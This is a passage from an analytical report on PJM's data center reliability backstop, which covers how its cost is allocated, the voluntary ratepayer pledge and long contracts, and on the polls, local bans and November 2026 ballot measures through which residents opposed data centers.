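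The household's cost of $21 a year is much smaller than the increases that followed the 2024 capacity auction, but it would grow if an area had several canceled projects or a small population. In comments written in March, the Joint Consumer Advocates (2026), six consumer offices from Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, gave a much larger example. They asked who would pay if PJM bought capacity for 5 GW of data centers in the area of the Pennsylvania utility PPL and no supplier had a contract to serve those data centers.

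Costs can also fall on the wrong customers when a data center does open. In states with retail competition, several suppliers serve the same area. Suppose one supplier's households have a peak load of 3,000 MW and another's businesses have 2,000 MW. A third supplier signs up the data center, which opens in October. If PJM divides the $42 million by the previous summer's peaks, the third supplier has no load on record and pays nothing. The households' supplier pays about $25 million and the businesses' supplier pays the rest. The consumer advocates warned of this problem, which utilities could avoid by assigning the charge directly to the data center's supplier.

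If a supplier failed to pay, PJM would divide the unpaid charges among the other suppliers paying for the backstop. If that supplier owed a tenth of the total, the others' charges would rise by about 11 percent.

### What PJM changed after FERC's order

The July plan measured an area's growth by subtracting its forecast summer load for 2026 from its forecast for 2028. That method seems to count demand from electric cars and new houses as well as data centers. The revised plan counts only firm growth in large loads, which utilities would have to report before bidding opens.

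Suppose one area expects 1,500 MW of new data centers and another expects 500 MW of ordinary growth. The second area would pay a quarter of the cost under the July formula, even though it had no new data centers, but nothing under the revised formula. The revision also starts from the actual 2026 summer peak and uses newer information about data centers, which should reduce charges for projects that utilities have already removed from their forecasts.

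PJM also lowered the collateral. In July, it had asked suppliers to post $1.5 million for each megawatt they were responsible for. That would be $750 million for the 500 MW in the example, more than the $630 million the area would pay over 15 years if prices stayed the same. A supplier might have had to borrow against its other business to post that much, and its customers would probably have paid the interest. The consulting firm ICF concluded that the revised plan reduces the risks for utilities, Howland reported.

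The revision drops an exemption that would have let some city-owned and cooperative utilities stay out of the purchase if they couldn't charge the cost to their large customers. This leaves fewer ways to avoid a share of the bill, but those utilities' other customers may now have to cover costs that can't be charged to the large ones, which the exemption was meant to prevent.

PJM would still bill suppliers by area, and a "firm" data center can still open late. When PJM filed the original plan, it said success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts, according to Howland. The new formula makes this easier because PJM would bill suppliers in the areas that expect data centers, but a state would still have no customer to charge if the data center never arrives.

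### Should data centers do the buying?

PJM first considered a design that would have avoided much of this problem. In its *Reliability Backstop Design Working Paper* (2026), released on February 18, PJM wanted buyers to decide how much capacity they needed and how much they would pay. By March 5, it had decided to set the amount itself and divide the cost afterward.

The consumer advocates objected that forecasts include data centers nobody will build, while a binding bid shows what a company is willing to pay for. They wanted PJM to buy only as much capacity as data centers bid for, and to remove new data centers from the regular auction. Under their proposal, a large new customer could connect after June 1, 2028 only if it had backstop capacity, supplied its own, or agreed to lose power before other customers.

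The market monitor proposed a dedicated auction for data centers. Each data center would bid for enough 15-year capacity to cover its own load and a share of the region's reserves. The auction would match it with particular new plants, and it would sign contracts directly with their owners. If the data center's owner canceled the project, the plants' owners would have a claim against the company and its collateral, and households would owe nothing. The monitor said that making PJM or local utilities a party to the contracts "would impose data center costs and risks on other customers."

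Several companies that build or own power plants also wanted data centers to determine the amount. NRG, which owns plants and sells retail electricity, said offers from large customers or their suppliers should set the target. MAREC Action, a group of renewable energy developers, said in comments collected by PJM (2026) that the backstop should not displace private contracts, which it considered more efficient in most cases. It thought PJM should first help plants that already have connection agreements.

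Utilities were more concerned about who would owe the money. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative, which supplies local cooperatives, wanted PJM to recover any unpaid charges only from the buyers and sellers that took part. East Kentucky Power Cooperative preferred direct agreements between data centers and power plants. In June, both cooperatives joined Dominion, Exelon, PPL, PSEG and a third cooperative in presenting an alternative to PJM's plan, according to PJM's *Draft Minutes* (2026).

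The Data Center Coalition told PJM that its members needed to know the rules before they could choose between signing a private contract, joining the backstop and accepting curtailment. The consumer advocates thought this was fair. The problem became harder to resolve in October, when FERC rejected PJM's rule for cutting power to data centers without new supply.

That rejection also weakens the case for relying on voluntary bids. A data center that can connect anyway, and keep its power for as long as everyone else does, has little reason to commit to 15 years of payments. If data centers bid for only 1,000 MW of a 6,000 MW shortage, 5,000 MW would remain. PJM's method would cover the whole shortage, at the risk of charging people who didn't cause it. The monitor's auction protects other customers better, but it would probably get enough capacity built only if data centers without supply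 had to wait or accept interruptions.

Data centers should be able to afford this charge. The $42 million a year in the example above would be less than 0.3 percent of the roughly $15 billion it costs to build a 500 MW site.

### Is the ratepayer protection pledge binding?

President Trump announced a "ratepayer protection pledge" in his State of the Union address on February 24, 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4, and more companies joined later. The companies promised to build, bring or buy new generation for their data centers, "paying the full cost of those resources." They also agreed to pay for the power lines they need. The White House said it wanted them to pay for this power and infrastructure "whether they use it or not."

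That last phrase covers the canceled data center. But the pledge is voluntary, and nothing in PJM's plan makes a signer pay when its project is late. A household in the earlier example could not use the pledge to get its $21 back. Many projects belong to developers that build first and look for a tenant later, and a promise by Microsoft or Meta doesn't cover a building that neither company rents.

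The Joint Consumer Advocates treated the pledge as useful evidence of what the companies had agreed to, and pointed out that most of the signers could easily afford it. Microsoft was worth about $3 trillion in March and had a credit rating of AAA, the highest possible. Oracle's rating was BBB, near the bottom of investment grade, so relying on a 15-year promise from Oracle is riskier than relying on one from Microsoft.

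Contracts and state rules can make the promise binding. A state could require a data center to show a signed supply contract before it gets electric service, or include the data center's share of the backstop charge in its retail rate. A utility could require enough collateral to cover several years of payments. These measures would apply to companies whether or not they had signed the pledge.

### Do long contracts shift risk to customers?

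With one-year capacity payments, the owner of a new plant loses money if data center demand fades and the price falls. A 15-year contract moves much of that risk to whoever pays for the contract, which is why lenders like it.

Before 2025/2026, the average auction price was $116.30 per megawatt-day. If prices returned to that level after PJM had bought 6,831 MW at $555, the separate charge would rise from about $570 million to $1.1 billion a year. Customers would still pay less overall, because the rest of the region's capacity would cost over $10 billion less than it does at $325. But the areas responsible for the backstop would pay a high price for plants that the region might no longer need.

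Investors would keep the risks of building and running the plant. PJM would pay only for capacity the plant delivered, so customers would not cover cost overruns or a plant that never opened. If PJM later lowered its rating for that type of plant, it would pay the owner for fewer megawatts. An owner whose plant was late would owe 20 percent of the contract price for up to three years, after which PJM would cancel the contract. For 100 MW of accredited capacity at $555, the maximum penalty would be about $12 million, or roughly 3 percent of the cost of building a gas plant that size. That may be too little to stop a developer from abandoning a project when costs rise.

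In a study described by Advanced Energy United, Aurora Energy Research expected the backstop to weaken investors' confidence in the wider market and raise costs for consumers. A developer who hopes for a second round of 15-year contracts has a reason not to build for a one-year price now, although PJM describes the purchase as a one-time event. Aurora also estimated that the $15 billion investment the White House called for would buy only 6 to 10 GW, while it expected a shortage of 24 GW by 2030. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts, so the shortage may be smaller.

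If the region wants plants that last for decades, someone has to take a long-term risk, and the need for those plants depends on the plans of data center companies. Under the monitor's design, a company that changed its plans would have to pay what it owed or find another buyer for the capacity. Under PJM's revised plan, it could leave other customers in its former area to pay, unless their state had already made it agree to cover the cost.

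## Why do residents oppose data centers near them?

Residents object to data centers mainly because of how they expect the buildings to affect their area. Their concerns include higher electricity bills, water use, pollution, noise and the loss of open land. Opponents stopped or delayed dozens of projects in 2025 and 2026, but blocking one site has little effect on their own bills because PJM buys capacity for the whole region.

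### Opposition in the polls

In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71 percent of Americans opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support artificial intelligence, according to *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). Forty-eight percent were strongly opposed, and 7 percent were strongly in favor. Gallup modeled the question on one it asks about nuclear plants, which 53 percent opposed in the same survey.

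Other national polls found less opposition than Gallup did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49 percent opposed in a survey that also ended in March. Part of the gap may be because Gallup offered four answers, none of them neutral. In an earlier Emerson College Polling survey of Pennsylvanians, 42 percent opposed a data center in or near their community, 34 percent supported one, and 24 percent were neutral or had no opinion.

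Polls show more clearly that opposition is rising than how high it is. Annenberg's figure rose to 61 percent by the summer. POLITICO (2026) found that opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28 percent in January to 50 percent in October.

Polls in three PJM states also show strong opposition. The figures below come from Halper, Clement and colleagues' *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against them*; Quinnipiac University's *44% of Voters Say They Are Financially Worse Off* (2026); and the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the Benefits* (2026).

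| State | Dates in 2026 | Sample | View of a data center in their own community | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | March 26–31 | 1,101 registered voters | 35% comfortable | 69% comfortable in 2023 |
| Pennsylvania | July 9–13 | 895 registered voters | 74% opposed, 16% in support | 68% opposed, 20% in support in February |
| New Jersey | September 24–27 | 1,004 adults | 72% opposed, 21% in support | |

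A poll commissioned by two lobbying firms found that utility costs and data centers were among Maryland voters' main concerns (News From The States, 2026). The November ballot measures are the best evidence for Ohio.

Distance explains only a small part of the opposition, although Jones describes the national mood as "not in my backyard." In New Jersey, 72 percent of respondents opposed a data center in their own town, 64 percent opposed one in a neighboring county, and 62 percent opposed them in the state in general. Six in ten likely Pennsylvania voters did not want the country to build AI data centers at all, according to The Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026). Only 8 percent of Americans who oppose data centers live near one, according to a report cited by Fortune (2026). Most opponents are therefore judging by what they have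 heard or expect, and some object to AI itself.

### How much do electricity bills matter?

In April, Gallup asked people to explain their position in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or a better use for the land, and a similar share mentioned economic harm, including higher utility bills. Fewer than one in five therefore mentioned bills specifically, unless many of those who said "energy" meant its price.

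Gallup's March survey found a similar pattern. Among people worried about the environment, 78 percent opposed a local data center, compared with 52 percent of those who were not worried. The gap was much smaller for worry about the availability and cost of energy, with 73 percent of those worried and 65 percent of those not worried opposed.

Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard, tried to measure how much each concern matters, using a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans from November 2025. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes the results. Two thirds of respondents expected a nearby data center to raise electricity prices. People who expected lower prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than those who expected higher prices. That difference shrank by about half after Ansolabehere accounted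 for views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor.

"Quality of life" is a broad phrase, though. Someone who dislikes data centers because of bills may also say that one would make the community a worse place to live, so the answer may partly restate the opposition it is supposed to explain. The survey was also taken before most of the rise in opposition, when the public was almost evenly divided.

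When pollsters ask directly about electricity bills, people express about as much concern over them as over the environment. Stockton University's *Stockton Poll* found that 54 percent of New Jersey voters were very concerned about data centers' effect on electricity costs and 50 percent about their environmental effects. In Virginia, Halper and colleagues reported, 57 percent thought data centers were hurting home energy bills and 59 percent the local environment.

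Charging data centers their full share of power costs would therefore address only some of the objections, because it would not make the sites quieter or smaller. Still, in Virginia Commonwealth University's *Voters question Virginia's direction and oppose sales tax exemption for data centers* (2026), 81 percent of registered voters wanted data centers to pay extra fees for the demand they add.

### What opponents have stopped

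Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, counted at least 48 US projects, worth $156 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. It counted at least 75 more, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune. These totals combine canceled projects with delayed ones, so much of the electricity demand may still appear later or elsewhere.

One of the largest cases is in Prince William County, Virginia, which changed its zoning to allow as many as 37 data centers on 1,700 acres at the edge of Manassas National Battlefield Park. After a legal fight that lasted years, the county's board of supervisors stopped defending the changes in court in April 2026 and abandoned the project. Elsewhere in Virginia, a developer shelved a $1 billion campus planned for 515 acres east of Richmond, and residents of Fauquier County fought a project called "Gigaland,"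 which is also on Data Center Watch's list, according to Halper and colleagues.

Data center opponents in Frederick County, Maryland, wanted a public vote on the issue, but the state's Supreme Court upheld a decision blocking it in June (Key, 2026, *Maryland Supreme Court Upholds Decision Blocking Frederick County Data Center Referendum*). In that month's primaries, anger over proposed data centers helped remove politicians in some Maryland counties, according to observers in WTOP News' *Data center frustrations cause upheaval in Maryland county primaries* (2026).

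Opponents in Vineland, New Jersey, failed to stop the state's largest data center. It is already running, and one family a mile away hears a constant mechanical hum that shakes their daughter's windows, according to Johnson (2026) in *"You sold us out!" Vineland residents keep fighting anyway*. Other towns in the state acted before a developer could build. Pemberton Township passed New Jersey's first local ban on data centers in February 2026, and several towns followed with their own restrictions, News 12 reported.

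Ohio had 125 local moratoriums on data centers by the November election (Rogelberg, 2026). A moratorium usually pauses approvals while officials write new rules, so it may only delay a project. In the Columbus suburb of Hilliard, Amazon began building a data center between a playground and an elementary school. One mother there started collecting signatures for a statewide ban, The Inquirer (2026) reported.

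State legislatures have been slower to act. Virginia exempts data centers from sales tax on their equipment, and 72 percent of voters in the Virginia Commonwealth University poll opposed such an exemption. State Senator Louise Lucas tried and failed to end the exemption in the 2026 budget, according to Augusta Free Press. Governor Abigail Spanberger had resisted ending it, arguing that the state should keep its commitments and first work out how much local revenue it would lose.

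### The November 2026 ballot measures

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77 percent of voters across all the measures sided against data centers.

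More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where the industry lost all 21, as The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* reported. All ten communities that voted on outright bans passed them, according to The Blade's *Ohio voters reject large data centers in all 10 communities with bans on ballot* (2026). In Wilmington, city leaders asked voters to rezone four parcels for data centers, and roughly 80 percent voted against each rezoning.

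New Jersey, also in PJM, had measures on the ballot too. In Joliet, in the part of Illinois that is in PJM, nearly 80 percent voted against having the city council approve AI data centers, according to *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026). Four townships near St. Louis voted no by similar margins, but they are in a different grid region. The other states on Mahoney's list are California, Florida, Kansas, Maine, Nevada and Wisconsin.

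Mahoney overstates the results in writing that voters in all the places where data centers lost banned construction or halted planned projects. The Joliet vote was advisory, so the council can still approve a data center. Most of the places that voted already had a local dispute, and more than half of the measures began as citizen petitions, so the places were not a random sample. Even so, 77 percent is close to what pollsters found in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

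Opponents of data centers in Ohio hope to put a constitutional amendment banning big data centers on the 2027 ballot. High turnout in November made that harder because the state requires signatures equal to a percentage of the votes in the last race for governor, according to Kasler (2026), *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers in Ohio*.

### Power prices in the 2026 campaigns

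Candidates in both parties tried to distance themselves from data centers, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). POLITICO's polling may explain why: supporting data center construction slightly helped a candidate in January, but by October it lost more support than it gained.

Electricity costs were an issue for both parties. In Quinnipiac's July poll of Pennsylvania, 51 percent of Republicans and 52 percent of Democrats called energy costs important to their choice for governor. The parties differed more on data centers, which 34 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats called important. Only 24 percent of voters approved of Governor Josh Shapiro's handling of data centers, but 56 percent approved of his work overall, so the issue had not yet hurt him much.

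Many politicians treated the two issues as one. The Daily Record (2026) reported that April Rose, a Republican delegate in Maryland, called for limits on data centers together with more gas and nuclear plants. The article also said that PJM's market monitor had called data centers the "primary reason" for higher prices. Like the headlines in May, the article applied a finding about capacity to power prices in general.

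"Rightly or wrongly, voters blame data centers for their increased electricity bills," the director of a Fairleigh Dickinson University poll said in Friedman (2026), *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds*. The evidence supports the voters' view better than it supports the headlines, because capacity costs were the main cause of New Jersey's large bill increases in June 2025, and the monitor attributes most of those costs to data centers.

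It is harder to say how many votes the issue moved. More than half of midterm voters said in a national poll that AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor, according to Miller, but the question covered far more than electricity. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground races, though Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in the result, released the poll (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue*, 2026).

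### What a host community gains

Loudoun County, Virginia, has gained more from data centers than almost anywhere else. Taxes from data centers have helped pay for schools and other services, and the county has lowered property taxes by 30 percent over the past decade, according to Halper and colleagues. Yet in a poll co-sponsored by George Mason University, only 25 percent of Loudoun voters thought data centers had a positive effect on property tax rates, and 51 percent thought they made tax bills worse. Terry Clower, a public policy professor at the university, found this surprising and said residents should look at their tax bills.

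Rising house prices may explain some of the disagreement. If the 30 percent refers to the tax rate, a homeowner whose house gained 50 percent in value would pay 5 percent more than before, though the bill would have been even higher without the data centers.

Jobs are the other main benefit. In Virginia, 56 percent of voters said data centers help job growth, and 55 percent of the supporters in Gallup's survey gave jobs as a reason. Much of the work is in construction and ends when the building opens. Construction unions benefit from this work, and one of them, the International Union of Operating Engineers, sponsored the Fairleigh Dickinson poll. In that poll, 65 percent of New Jersey voters wanted to pause data centers until the state builds more power plants. Building those plants would also provide work for the union's members.

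Landowners can gain as well, since a developer may pay far more for farmland than a farmer would. A ban or a reversed rezoning can prevent that sale. President Trump has said that communities that block data centers are choosing poverty over "tremendous amounts of money," according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

These benefits stay mostly in the host county, while the effect on capacity prices spreads across PJM. Suppose a data center's taxes save a local homeowner $1,000 a year. The rise to the first record capacity price costs a household with 2.5 kilowatts of peak demand about $220 a year, so the homeowner comes out ahead even if data centers caused the entire rise. A similar household two counties away pays the same $220 and receives none of the tax money.

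### Does blocking a site lower bills?

If a town in PJM refuses a 300 MW data center, the effect on the capacity price depends on where the developer goes and how short of capacity the region is.

| What happens next | Change in PJM's capacity price |
|---|---|
| The developer builds in another PJM county | None |
| The developer leaves PJM while the region is far short of capacity | None, because the price stays at the cap |
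| The developer leaves PJM when there is enough supply to bring the price below the cap | A drop of roughly $12 to $21 per megawatt-day |

In the first case, the same 300 MW returns to PJM's forecast under another utility or county. The town may avoid paying for some local power lines, but its households pay the same capacity price as before. A statewide ban has the same problem, because a developer who could not build in Ohio might build in Pennsylvania instead.

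If the developer leaves the region, PJM needs about 280 MW less accredited capacity. That would not have lowered the price in the July 2026 auction, because about thirty projects of this size, or 9,000 MW, would have had to leave before the price fell below the cap. If utilities' new forecasts reduce the shortage to 630 MW, the low end of what analysts expect, and supply stays the same, only about eight projects, or another 2,300 MW, would have to leave.

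Beyond that point, each project that leaves would lower the price. The drop in the table, based on PJM's demand curve for 2028/2029, would save the household described above about $11 to $20 a year. Every household in the region would save a similar amount, whether or not its town had refused a project. A town of 10,000 households would save $110,000 to $200,000 a year in total. A 300 MW data center costs about $9 billion to build, so a yearly tax of 0.1 percent of that would bring in $9 million. Lower power bills are therefore a weak reason for one town to refuse a project, although refusals by many towns could save the region a great deal.

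The savings would also come late, because PJM sets capacity prices years ahead. If voters blocked a project in November 2026, that would probably not affect the capacity price until the May 2027 auction, which covers the delivery year starting in June 2030. Energy prices could change earlier, from the day the data center would have opened.

Rejecting a data center protects a town from noise, water use and the loss of farmland much better than from higher power bills, because those first three problems are local. If the developer builds in the next county instead, the town keeps its fields and quiet, but its power bills are no lower.

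Local opposition can also raise prices when it blocks new power plants. If one town rejects a data center and another rejects a gas plant that could have supplied it, the region is as short of power as before.
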